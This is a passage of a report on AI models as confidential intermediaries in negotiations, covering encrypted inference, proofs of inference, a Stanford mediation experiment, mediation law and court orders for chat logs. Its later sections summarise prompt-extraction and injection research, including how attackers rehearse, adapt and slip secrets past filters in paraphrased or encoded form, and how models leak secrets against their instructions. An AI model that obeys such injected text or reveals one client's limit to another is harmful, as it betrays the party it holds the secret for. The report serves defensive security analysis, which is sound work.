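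In a survey taken after the farmers had bid, 78 per cent agreed that keeping their bids confidential was important and 3 per cent disagreed. Most of them probably did not know how the system worked. For Danisco and DKS, the main benefit may have been avoiding negotiations over who could see the data and who would be liable for a leak. Bogetoft and colleagues rejected a cheaper design in which one organisation would decrypt the bids with the names removed, because a monopolist could still learn from anonymous bids how much farmers would sell at other prices. They also argue that a secure hardware box is not equivalent, since it would hold all the bids in readable form and somebody would have to install, update and back it up.

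### Why a language model is harder

The auction needed little more than addition and comparison, but an intermediary that reads documents has to answer questions that nobody knows how to write as a small circuit. In an example from Duddu and He, Alice holds a medical note and Bob wants to know whether the symptoms it describes are consistent with stable angina. A circuit can check whether a number exceeds a threshold or whether two words match exactly, but the note may describe the symptoms in any words.

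The parties could instead use the language model itself as the circuit, because a model is a long calculation. But a model with seven billion parameters performs roughly seven billion multiplications for each token, while comparing the two prices takes 40 one-bit gates. The model also needs exponentials and divisions, which are awkward for these protocols. The cryptography would protect only the inputs and the intermediate steps, so if the model wrote the buyer's limit into its reply to the seller, he would see the limit when he decrypted the reply.

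Duddu and He quote about five minutes per token for a seven-billion-parameter model under multiparty computation, and about eight minutes for BumbleBee (2025), which runs on ordinary processors. They also report that BOLT (2024) exchanges about 60 gigabytes of data and Iron 285 gigabytes. By comparison, running a model inside a TEE adds less than 7 per cent to the time. Newer multiparty systems use graphics chips. *FuseFSS* (June 2026) splits the work between two semi-honest servers and takes about a quarter less time than the leading earlier system of its type on BERT-large, a much smaller model that analyses text rather than writing it.

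The most recent results for models of about eight billion parameters come from homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate on encrypted data and return an encrypted answer. Normally one user holds the key, so two negotiators would have to split it. *Cerium* (2025) spreads the calculation over several graphics chips, while *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) uses one. Both process an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens. *ROSETTA* (2026) measures the time to generate each further token. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026) goes furthest by also choosing each token under encryption, so the user can stay offline until the reply is complete.

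| Source | Date | Model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cerium* | December 2025 | Llama-3-8B | 43 seconds for the prompt on eight chips, or 241 seconds on one |
| *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* | September 2026 | Llama-3-8B | 366 seconds for the prompt on one chip |
| *ROSETTA* | September 2026 | Three models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3-8B | 1.3 to 6.8 minutes per further token |
| *Static Bootstrap Placement* | October 2026 | GPT-2 small | 544 seconds per further token |

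Without encryption, one of Cerium's chips processes the same prompt in 0.02 seconds, about 12,000 times as fast. At ROSETTA's speeds, a 300-token reply would take 6.5 to 34 hours. An intermediary that answered only "yes" or "no" would need just one token, and a wait of 43 seconds would be tolerable. But 128 tokens leaves room for only about a hundred words of material from both sides combined, and a model that has to answer immediately cannot work through a hard question first.

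### Proving which model ran

Cryptography can also guard against an operator that secretly uses another model or alters the answer. In a zero-knowledge proof of inference, the operator publishes a commitment to the model's weights, a short string that fixes them without revealing them. With each answer, it sends a proof that those weights produced that answer. The proof expresses the calculation as equations between whole numbers, and the recipient tests random combinations of them, which a false calculation would almost certainly fail. The operator still runs the model on readable text, so it can see both limits. Like remote attestation, the proof identifies the model but does not show that the model is fair.

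These proofs have become much faster to produce. *DiFR* (2025) cites a 2025 system that needed 2,646 seconds per token for a seven-billion-parameter model. According to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), zkLLM, a 2024 system, needs 388 seconds to prove one run of a model of that size. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which can prove runs of Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters that uses about 16 billion of them for each token. According to Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, FlashProve handles about 111 tokens per second on one graphics chip. But by default, each proof checks only one token of the reply, and the text before that token can be up to 1,024 tokens long.

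Solberg's own system, also from November 2026, covers every token of a reply. Proving 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion parameters takes 92.5 seconds, 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and costs about 6 cents. However, the proofs disclose values from inside the calculation, so they are not zero-knowledge. In a negotiation, the calculation includes the other side's message. An auditor trusted by both sides could check such a proof, but the buyer and seller could not safely exchange it.

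Both systems produce proofs for a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary models round their calculations in ways that vary with the hardware and the workload. Sable's whole-number version has the same most likely next token as the original model at 86 per cent of positions. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that such a proof covers a substitute for the model that providers serve. This matters for a commercial service that has advertised a particular model, but two negotiators can agree to use the whole-number version if it is good enough for the task.

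Song proposes leaving the model unchanged and checking random samples of its calculation. The design also keeps hidden parts of the prompt secret, which would let the buyer check a result without reading the seller's message. At the default settings, an operator could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass the check. That may be acceptable for detecting a provider that saves money by running a cheaper model, but a dishonest intermediary would need to change only the price.

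## A confidential language model between two negotiators: the Stanford experiment

Encrypted language models are still too slow to hold a conversation, so two negotiators who want a language model as their intermediary have to let it read their messages unencrypted. Two Stanford researchers, Yang and Nyarko (2026), tried this with real people in January 2026 and published the results that December in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*. They knew of no earlier published study in which a confidential language model mediated between two real parties and proposed a deal that would bind them if both accepted.

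### The domain sale

The participants were U.S. adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They played a version of a Harvard Law School teaching exercise in which a geography teacher has bought a web domain by mistake and a small-business owner wants it. Each buyer and seller bargained by text chat, and either could make a binding offer with a price and, optionally, other terms. Everyone earned $3, plus a bonus of up to $3 that depended on how good the final agreement was for them. The instructions said that the two sides were not competing for the bonus and that there would be no bonus without an agreement.

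Prolific assigned the participants at random to two groups. In the control group, whatever the pair agreed was final. In the treatment group, pairs that reached an agreement continued as follows:

1. An agent running on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, interviewed the buyer and the seller separately for three minutes each. It had their chat and their agreement but not their confidential role instructions, which they could paste in if they wished.
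2. Another agent read the agreement and both interviews and wrote a replacement deal.
3. The buyer and the seller each accepted or rejected the replacement in private. Unless both accepted, the original agreement stood.

Of the 344 people who negotiated, 319 reached an agreement and rated it, 168 of them in the control group and 151 in the treatment group. They gave these average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7:

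| Statement | Control | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| I am satisfied with the final agreement | 4.90 | 5.64 |
| The agreement feels fair to both sides | 4.84 | 5.55 |
| I am satisfied with the process | 5.20 | 5.84 |
| The other side is satisfied | 5.64 | 5.99 |
| The agreement is clear and easy to implement | 6.17 | 6.21 |

All the differences except the last are statistically significant. For satisfaction with the agreement, the main outcome, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.38 to 1.11 points.

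Both sides accepted the replacement in 65 of the 75 pairs for which Yang and Nyarko had complete data. In nine pairs only one side accepted, and in one pair neither did.

The agents kept the price the same in 73 of the 75 proposals and lowered it in the other two, and the median was $2,500 before and after. Every proposal contained additional terms. Only 12 of the 75 original agreements had contained any, and these mostly restated the price or who would own the domain. Seventy proposals dealt with the closing date or payment, 65 with how the seller would transfer the domain and who would pay the fees, and 33 with assurances about the domain or related assets.

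A lawyer could have written many of these terms from a standard form without knowing anybody's secrets. The interviews did help rule some terms out. Public recognition or promotion came up in 109 of the 152 interviews, perhaps often because the agent suggested it, but only 29 of the 105 people with a classifiable view wanted it. That preference is useful to know when drafting a contract, but few people would have needed a promise of confidentiality to reveal it.

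### Why it is safer to talk after the price is fixed

The procedure is a version of the post-settlement settlement, which the negotiation theorist Howard Raiffa proposed in 1985. The parties first make a deal in the usual way. A neutral third party then talks to each in private and looks for a deal that both would prefer.

Suppose the buyer and seller of the machine have signed a deal at 600, and the buyer needs the machine by Friday. Before signing, she hid the deadline because the seller could have held out for a higher price. Now she can safely mention it, because she can refuse any new proposal and keep the original deal. The seller, who had avoided looking eager, can admit that he wants his workshop cleared this week. The third party proposes delivery on Thursday, which benefits them both.

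Yang and Nyarko cite an experiment by Onderstal and Yang (2020) that supports this reasoning. Suppliers competing for a contract knew which location the buyer valued most, which was also the cheapest for them to serve. Only 42 per cent of bidders recommended it before the auction, when doing so might have driven the price down, compared with 94 per cent of suppliers who had already won.

The protection has limits because the signed deal becomes the fallback for another negotiation. Suppose early delivery is worth 80 to the buyer and costs the seller 10. Any extra payment between 10 and 80 would leave both better off, which creates a new bargaining zone and gives the buyer a reason to understate the 80. Yang and Nyarko acknowledge this objection, though their agents mostly avoided the problem by leaving the price unchanged. A buyer who expects to deal with the same seller again also has a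 reason to keep her limit of 900 secret after signing.

The experiment therefore did not test an intermediary that holds both sides' reservation values while the price is still being negotiated. A participant who told the agent that she would have paid twice as much was revealing a limit that could no longer affect the price. During the negotiation, each side has a reason to misreport its limit. A post-settlement procedure also cannot help parties who fail to make a deal. The seller at 500 and the buyer at 600 in the first section's example walked away from each other, so they would never have reached the interview. In the experiment, 11 of the 172 pairs likewise made no deal.

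Earlier software for post-settlement settlements did much worse. Yang and Nyarko describe a 1997 study by Rangaswamy and Shell in which 14 pairs with inefficient agreements reached the post-settlement stage. Six reopened the deal and three improved it. In a 2016 study by Gettinger and colleagues, 163 pairs had inefficient agreements, 52 entered the stage and 21 improved their deal. Those systems calculated proposals from numerical preferences that users had entered before negotiating, some of which had since changed. Users also had to resume bargaining with each other. The Stanford agents asked about preferences after the negotiation, in ordinary conversation, and left each person only a yes-or-no decision.

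However, the success rates are not directly comparable. The earlier studies could use the users' stated preferences to calculate whether a new deal was better, whereas Yang and Nyarko infer it from whether people accepted the deal. People who accept a proposal presumably expect to be no worse off, but the experiment ended before anyone could find out how the added terms worked in practice.

### What the proposal could give away

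In this design, the buyer could not talk the interviewing agent into revealing what the seller had said, because that agent did not have the seller's interview. The agent that wrote the proposal had both interviews, but neither side could question it. The main route for leakage was therefore the proposal. If the buyer confides that she has a launch next week and the proposal then requires a transfer within 48 hours, the seller can guess that she is in a hurry. A participant could also have used the interview for prompt injection, by slipping in instructions to the agent writing the proposal.

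Yang and Nyarko did not measure leakage, in the main results or in the appendices. Their exit survey contained the five statements in the table and questions about demographics, use of AI and negotiating experience. It did not ask participants what they had held back from the agent, or what they could now guess about their partner. Yang and Nyarko counted which terms people wanted, based on the interviews, and analyzed the prices and types of terms in the proposals, but they did not compare the two sources to see whether one side's confidences had reached the other.

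They write that the high acceptance rate suggests participants treated the system as a neutral intermediary. But a person can accept a proposal because they like its terms, without trusting whoever wrote it. It would be more telling to know whether participants told the agent things they had hidden from their partner, and whether they would have done so with more than a $3 bonus at stake.

The satisfaction result has other possible explanations too. The control group had no interview, so part of the difference may come from the attention participants received, or from being offered something the instructions had described as a "win-win" improvement. Yang and Nyarko acknowledge this, and suggest giving future control groups a comparable conversation and scoring the deals objectively. Adding a group whose agent read only the public chat could show how much the confidential interviews contributed.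 The study also covered only one scenario, and participants had no reason to attack the system because they earned nothing by discovering their partner's secrets.

### A mediator that knew both sides' priorities

Hale and Gratch (September 2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, gave a language model private information while the parties were still arguing. The dispute was over a basketball jersey. The buyer says the seller sent the wrong one, the seller says the buyer misread the listing, and each has posted a bad review of the other. They have to settle the refund, the two reviews and who, if anyone, apologises.

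Before starting, each of the 164 human sellers divided 100 points among these issues to show how much each one mattered. GPT-4o always played the buyer, with fixed priorities that gave the refund 57 points. The researchers compared disputes with an AI mediator, a human mediator and no mediator. Both kinds of mediator could see both sides' points and post a message in the shared chat after each turn. In the AI version, a small model rated the need to intervene from one to ten, and if the score was above seven, a larger model, GPT-5, wrote the message.

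If the seller cares most about his reputation and the buyer about her money, a mediator who knows this can suggest a refund in return for removing the bad review. The AI suggested a trade-off at 38 per cent of its opportunities, compared with 7 per cent for the human mediators. When the two sides' priorities differed most, disputants with an AI mediator tended to score more points in total than those with a human one, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). The sellers' negative emotion, rated by another language model on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.24 to 0.18 after the AI's messages but did not fall significantly after the human mediators' messages.

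The AI did not clearly produce more settlements. The parties walked away from 47 per cent of disputes with an AI mediator, 54 per cent without a mediator and 58 per cent with a human one, but differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The human mediators were paid participants from Prolific with no professional training, so the study does not show how the AI would compare with an experienced mediator.

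Like the Stanford experiment, this one did not test secrecy. The mediators had instructions on when to step in, for instance if the argument became heated, but none to keep the points confidential. In one example, the AI begins by summarising in the shared chat what each side wants. This helps in a quarrel where the parties have already stated their demands, but a mediator that handled reservation values the same way would reveal the buyer's limit in its opening sentence. Hale and Gratch also collected priorities rather than limits, so their mediator had information that the refund mattered more to the buyer than an apology, but not the smallest refund she would have accepted.

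### Duties to two clients

A fiduciary is someone whom the law requires to act loyally on another's behalf, as a lawyer must for a client. In 2016 the legal scholar Jack Balkin argued that some companies that collect personal information, which he called information fiduciaries, should owe similar duties to the people it comes from. Yang and Nyarko borrow the term for their intermediary, although no law imposed a duty on it. The design of the experiment protected the participants, above all by giving them the right to refuse.

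Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to Balkin's idea in 2019. According to Yang and Nyarko's summary, Khan and Pozen argued that a for-profit company cannot be loyal to both its users and its shareholders, and that the label may do little except delay stricter regulation. Andrew Tuch replied in 2021 that fiduciary law routinely deals with people who owe duties to several parties. He added that the objection confuses a company's duties with those of its managers, who are the ones answerable to shareholders.

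Yang and Nyarko think the objection is weaker for an intermediary that serves two individuals in one transaction and does not make money from their information. That description fits a university experiment well, but it may not fit a commercial service. An insurer might use a settlement service like Cybersettle thousands of times and an injured claimant only once, so the company running the service would have more reason to please the insurer.

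The intermediary also cannot be loyal to both sides when the only question is the price, so it can only apply a rule that both have accepted. After they settle, the conflict between the two sides largely disappears, because the intermediary is looking for changes that benefit both.

Other legal scholars have proposed similar intermediaries. Eidenmüller (2024), in *Game Over*, described how AI was beginning to assist or replace human negotiators. According to Yang and Nyarko, in November 2026 he suggested an AI "contract embellisher" that would improve agreements much as the Stanford agents did, but he did not test it.

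Pelled and Naftali Ben-Zion (2026), in *Redesigning Disclosure Norms for AI-Mediated Commercial Negotiations*, start from the law on what negotiators must tell each other. At present a party generally either discloses a fact or withholds it. They propose three levels of disclosure:

- The AI alone receives the information and uses it only to design the contract.
- The other side receives it once the contract takes effect, so that nobody can enter negotiations just to steal information and leave.
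- The other side receives it before the contract, as under existing rules.

The seller of the machine might tell the AI about a worn bearing, for example, and the AI could add a warranty to the contract. The buyer would learn about the bearing after signing. This disclosure might also discourage lying, because the buyer could compare what the seller had told the AI with the machine itself. Pelled and Naftali Ben-Zion want the law to encourage negotiators to use such intermediaries. Their proposal depends on the intermediary keeping the first kind of information secret, even from people with the legal power to demand it.

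### Does mediation law cover an AI?

Many American states protect what people say in mediation from later use in court. It is doubtful whether this protection covers a conversation with an AI intermediary, and no court appears to have decided the question.

Legal definitions of a mediator are an obstacle. Washington's *RCW 7.07.010* defines a mediator as "an individual who conducts a mediation", which seems to exclude software. It also defines mediation as a process in which a mediator helps the parties, so without a human mediator there may be no mediation to protect. California's *Cal. Evid. Code § 1115* defines a mediator as a "neutral person". A company that runs an AI might argue that the company is a legal person, but the AI is not.

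Both laws also concern disputes. Washington's refers to an agreement between parties "regarding their dispute", and California's to communication between "disputants". The jersey quarrel would qualify. The sale of a web domain or a machine probably would not, even with a human intermediary, because the buyer and seller have no dispute yet. They would have to rely on a contract in which the intermediary promises confidentiality.

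A human mediator who uses AI as a tool is in a better position, at least in California. Kelly (2026), in *Does a Mediator Blow Privilege By Using AI?*, considers a mediator who has an AI program turn confidential case information into a timeline. Kelly, who played a central role in drafting California's mediation law, believes the timeline would be protected there if it was made for the purpose of the mediation, whether by a person or a program. Sharing it with outsiders would not end the protection. But the protection does not cover criminal cases, and federal judges sometimes decline to apply it.

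In many other states, confidentiality in mediation is a privilege, and people can lose a privilege by sharing the material. Kelly warns that a mediator might do so by using a public AI service whose terms allow the company to read conversations, train on them or pass them on. In February 2026, a federal court considered a similar question in *US v. Heppner*. A criminal defendant had uploaded case documents to the AI model Claude and sent the results to his attorney. The court rejected his claim of attorney-client privilege because Claude is not an attorney and because people can lose a privilege by sharing. Kelly writes that a service that promises confidentiality might fare better, but that this is far from guaranteed. Kim, in *What privacy leads must ask before allowing generative AI*, similarly warns companies about putting settlement proposals into unvetted AI services.

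### Court orders to keep and hand over chats

An AI company that wants to keep a secret may still have to obey a court. In May 2025, in a copyright lawsuit brought by the New York Times, a federal court ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered consumer ChatGPT conversations and content sent through its API, which other companies use to build products on its models. The obligation to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) required the company to keep what it had already set aside.

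An intermediary built on that API might have promised both negotiators that it would erase their limits after the sale. Even if it deleted its own copies, it could not have kept that promise, because OpenAI had to retain the text. A court order can thus undo the statelessness that Shumailov and colleagues recommend, even when neither negotiator is involved in the lawsuit.

The court then ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, and a district judge upheld the order on 5 January 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the sample was random and excluded business and API customers. According to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), the court thought users were sufficiently protected because the sample was a small part of tens of billions of logs, OpenAI would remove identifying details,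 and a protective order limited how the lawyers could use the material. In March 2026 the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

These orders were unlikely to reveal a buyer's limit to the seller, because the logs went to lawyers in an unrelated case who were looking for copied news articles. The risk would be greater in a lawsuit between the buyer and the seller. If the seller later claimed that the buyer had deceived him, he could ask the court for her conversation with the intermediary. Removing names would not protect her, since he would know whose conversation it was.

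Courts do refuse some requests for AI records. *Discoverability of AI Data* (Susskind, 2026) contrasts the order against OpenAI with an earlier ruling in the same case, in which the magistrate judge declined to make the New York Times produce records of its own use of AI. The newspaper would have had to review more than 80,000 entries, at an estimated cost of over $1 million, and the judge did not consider them relevant to the central issue. Neither reason would help the buyer much, because a lawyer could read the transcript of her three-minute interview in minutes, and it could be the most relevant document in a dispute about what she concealed.

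Courts can also demand a single user's records. In December 2026 a US federal judge rejected OpenAI's attempt to keep confidential the ChatGPT conversations linked to a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). The judge ordered their release with most redactions removed. A commercial negotiation would raise very different public interests, but the case shows that a company's objection may not be enough to keep a conversation private.

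Users may also have agreed to disclosure without noticing. In August 2026 OpenAI asked a court to dismiss a privacy lawsuit, arguing that its terms "expressly inform users" that it may disclose their prompts to third parties (MediaPost, *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit*, 2026). In a state where mediation confidentiality is a privilege, an opposing lawyer could use the same terms to argue that a negotiator had waived that privilege.

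A provider that runs the model on its own computers, as in an ordinary hosted service, can promise not to disclose a negotiator's limit voluntarily, but it cannot promise to withhold a stored conversation from a court or to delete one that a court has ordered it to keep. A stronger promise would require a service that stores no conversations, or hardware that prevents the provider from reading them.

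## Extraction and prompt injection: whether a model keeps a secret under pressure

Hardware that keeps the provider out would not stop the other negotiator, who is allowed to use the intermediary and has a reason to trick it. Under the midpoint rule, if the seller honestly reports a limit of 300 and the buyer reports 900, the machine sells for 600. If the seller gets the model to reveal the buyer's limit, he can report 900 himself and sell at that price, gaining 300. The buyer is unlikely to notice, because the seller's report looks like an honest one from a seller with a high limit.

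An AI intermediary has to guard each client's secret from the other, whereas most AI services have a clearer line between the party they serve and outsiders. A shop's chatbot, for example, holds the shop's instructions, and its customers are outsiders. The intermediary also cannot refuse to read what either client sends. Because the model reads everything as one sequence of tokens, it can follow text in either client's message as instructions.

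*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) distinguishes two routes for such an attack. In direct prompt injection, the attacker writes the instruction in his own message to the model, as when the seller types it into the chat. In indirect prompt injection, he plants it in something the model will read later, such as a web page, an email or a document like the engineer's report on the machine. Outsiders, such as the engineer, can also use the indirect route. An attacker can use either route to extract the 900, or to change the model's task so that it proposes 890 as a neutral price.

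### The 2024 contest

Researchers have mostly studied a simple version of the problem, in which the secret is a string of characters in the system prompt. Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues (2024) organised a contest on this version for SaTML, a conference on machine learning security, and describe it in *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*. The contest had two phases and 163 registered teams.

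In the first phase, teams built defences for GPT-3.5 and Llama-2. Each defence could combine a system prompt, a filter written in code, and a second language model that edited the reply. The organisers tested whether the protected model still answered ordinary questions, because a model that refuses everything would keep any secret. They accepted 44 of the 72 defences submitted.

In the second phase, teams attacked one another's defences. They could practise freely against versions with random secrets before making a limited number of scored attempts to extract a fixed secret. Only about 4 per cent of the attackers' 137,063 chats succeeded, but they bypassed every defence at least once. Longer chats succeeded more often, at about 11 per cent for those with four to seven attacker messages, compared with about 3 per cent for those with one.

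All three prize-winning defences planted decoy secrets in the system prompt, and attackers learned to discard the decoys. The code filters failed too, because attackers got the secret out in forms the filters did not recognise.

### The Nevan audit

In autumn 2026 Zoppi Serpa and colleagues played a similar game against far more models. Their audit, Nevan, covered the 363 text models available on 6 October 2026 through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies.

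Every model received the same system prompt, which contained a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it in any form. An AI agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and guided by a human researcher played the user and tried to obtain the code. The researchers counted the code as captured only when it appeared exactly in a reply. Their software hid the code from the attacking agent so the agent could not carry it from one conversation to the next.

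The agent captured the code from 296 of the 363 models. Another 50 answered normally but had not yet revealed the code by the end. The researchers discarded the remaining 17, which they could not reach with text, for example because the model handled only audio or was no longer available. Of the 346 models they could test, 86 per cent leaked the code. The agent also captured the code from four models released after the list was fixed.

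Most of the captures came quickly. One kind of request, sent in a single message, was enough for 116 models. Ready-made attacks produced 234 captures in all, and the agent then added 59 while working alone for about five and a half hours. About 2,700 further conversations, steered by the researcher, produced only one more.

The models that held out include most of the newest from the leading American developers:

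| Developer | Examples captured | Examples not captured |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| xAI | Grok 4.3, Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6, Grok 4.7 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2, Kimi K3 | None |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | None |

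Newer models were not always safer. GPT-5 kept the code secret, but its successors GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all leaked it. The model behind the attacking agent also leaked it, so a stronger attacker might have extracted more.

A capture shows that a model put a user's request above its system prompt at least once. The researchers did not repeat their attempts systematically, so the audit gives no leak rate for any model. A model that revealed the meaningless code might still protect a patient record or a bank password, because a secret with an obvious meaning might set off further safeguards. If a model was not captured, that shows only that these particular attempts failed. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues also noticed behaviour in one such model, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, that might let an attacker infer the code from its responses.

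A reservation value such as the 900 may be harder to protect than the code, because an intermediary has to use it whenever it judges an offer. The models in the audit never had to use the code. The audit also didn't count partial or paraphrased leaks. When the secret is a price, such leaks can be nearly as damaging as the exact figure, because a seller who learns only that the buyer would go above 850 has most of what he wanted.

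### Instructions hidden in documents

Nevan tested only direct injection. The largest public evidence on indirect injection comes from a competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran with several AI developers and two government institutes and describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* Each participant controlled one piece of outside content, such as an email or a file, that an AI agent would read while doing a task for somebody else. To succeed, the participant had to make the agent carry out a particular harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply to the user. A negotiator who sees only the intermediary's final proposal would be in the same position as that user.

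The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Real attackers would usually succeed less often, because the participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Gray Swan, the security firm that hosts the competition, has held further rounds. The latest was in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the developer Reflection.

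Developers report steady progress in their own tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5. On a Gray Swan benchmark, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time, down from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. When Opus 5 operated a web browser, attacks failed in all 129 test scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its next model, Claude Mythos 5.1, describes that model as the company's most robust so far on an external benchmark of indirect injection. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol robustness scores of 99.99 per cent against direct injection and 97.13 per cent against indirect injection.

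High scores can also mean that the test has become too easy. In *GPT-Red* (July 2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its latest models had saturated the common robustness tests, and described an AI attacker it had trained to find the remaining weaknesses. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

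### Attackers who adapt

Many published defences did well against a fixed list of known attacks but failed against attackers who studied the defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin et al., 2025) tested 12 recent defences, most of which had originally been reported to keep attackers' success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence, with considerable resources behind them, succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12.

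Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, measured how long such defences last. They put three secrets in the system prompt of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its safety filters switched off, and built an AI attacker that sent ten attacks per round and learned from the replies. After 25 rounds, no defence had failed completely. In longer runs, two of the most common defences, written security rules and screening of the user's messages, failed by round 49. The two strongest defences that relied on the model to obey instructions lasted 247 and 277 rounds. The attacker got almost nothing for a long time and then nearly everything within one round, so a short test would have made the defence look secure.

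The same researchers tested three models with their normal safety settings but no added defence. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed all three secrets within ten rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 revealed them over 300 rounds. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing, but their results agree with those of Nasr and colleagues.

### Low leak rates and many attempts

Models are getting better at keeping secrets. In 2024, contestants broke every defence, but most of the newest models from the leading American developers kept the code secret in the Nevan audit. An optimist could argue that a model that leaks once in 10,000 attempts may be good enough, since human brokers also sometimes reveal secrets by accident and people still use them.

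That depends on how many attempts the other side can make. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then after n attempts

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 0.5 per cent chance of success, the lowest rate for any model in the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, an attacker has a 39 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 99 per cent chance in 1,000. If the rate is one in 10,000, those chances fall to 1 per cent and 10 per cent. A human broker would stop dealing with a seller who tried 1,000 times to learn the buyer's limit, but a program could make that many attempts against an unmonitored model in an afternoon.

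Real attempts are not independent. The figures below, from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and from VentureBeat, can be compared with what the formula predicts from the success rate of a single attempt:

| Model | Attempts | Measured success | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 4.7 per cent | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 33.6 per cent | 38 per cent |
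| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 63 per cent | 99 per cent |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 1 | 17.8 per cent | |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 200 | 78.6 per cent | Nearly 100 per cent |

The attackers succeeded less often than the formula predicted, probably because some situations are much harder to attack than others and repeated failures are concentrated in the hard ones. Success also depends heavily on the setting. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts on Opus 4.6 failed. For the screen-operating version, added safeguards reduced the attack success rate from 78.6 to 57.1 per cent.

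But an attacker who learns from failed attempts can do better than the formula predicts, as the sudden collapses in the tests by Deep and colleagues show. In the public competition, successes against each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, and attackers showed no sign of running out of ideas, even against the strongest models.

An intermediary could cap the number of attempts, as Cybersettle and the Stanford experiment did. This helps less if the intermediary runs on a publicly available model, because the seller can set up his own copy with an invented limit and practise on it, much as the SaTML teams did before their scored attempts. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks and found that at least half of those against the Claude and GPT models worked again on the same model. A seller who had found such an attack in private might need only one or two tries in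 the real negotiation.

Keeping the choice of model secret would make attacks harder to rehearse, but rehearsal would still help, because the attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models between 44 and 81 per cent of the time. A company that uses the same service in thousands of cases, such as an insurer, could make few enough attempts in each case to avoid attention.

Better models therefore make a secret harder to extract, but not impossible. Few people would prepare thousands of attacks to gain 300 on a used machine. In the sale of a company, knowing the buyer's limit would be worth far more than the same effort.

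### Checks outside the model

Researchers who study these attacks mostly recommend that operators stop relying on the model to keep the secret and instead enforce secrecy with fixed rules in ordinary code, which attackers can't get around by persuasion. Deep and colleagues found one defence that held, a filter that blocked any reply containing text from the system prompt. They recorded no leaks in 15,000 attacks.

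The count of zero leaks is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers detected leaks by exact matching, the same method the filter used. A secret expressed in different words would have passed both unnoticed. The researchers acknowledge that this kind of check misses paraphrased and encoded leaks, which the SaTML attackers used to get past code filters.

Exact matching works better for a long random code than for a price. The number 900 might appear in a reply because the machine weighs 900 kilograms, and a reply can give away the buyer's limit without containing any number. If the filter visibly blocks a reply, the seller also learns that it contained something to block. A stricter output constraint would release only a price or "no deal", whatever the model wrote. A later design includes both restricted outputs and monitors that look for leaks.

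Deep et al. and Zoppi Serpa et al. also advise developers to keep secrets out of the prompt. An intermediary can follow this advice when the secret is a number. For example, each side can enter its price limit into a conventional program that calculates the price, while the language model negotiates delivery dates and warranties without receiving the limits. The advice doesn't help when the secret is in a document that the model has to read.

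### Separating instructions from data

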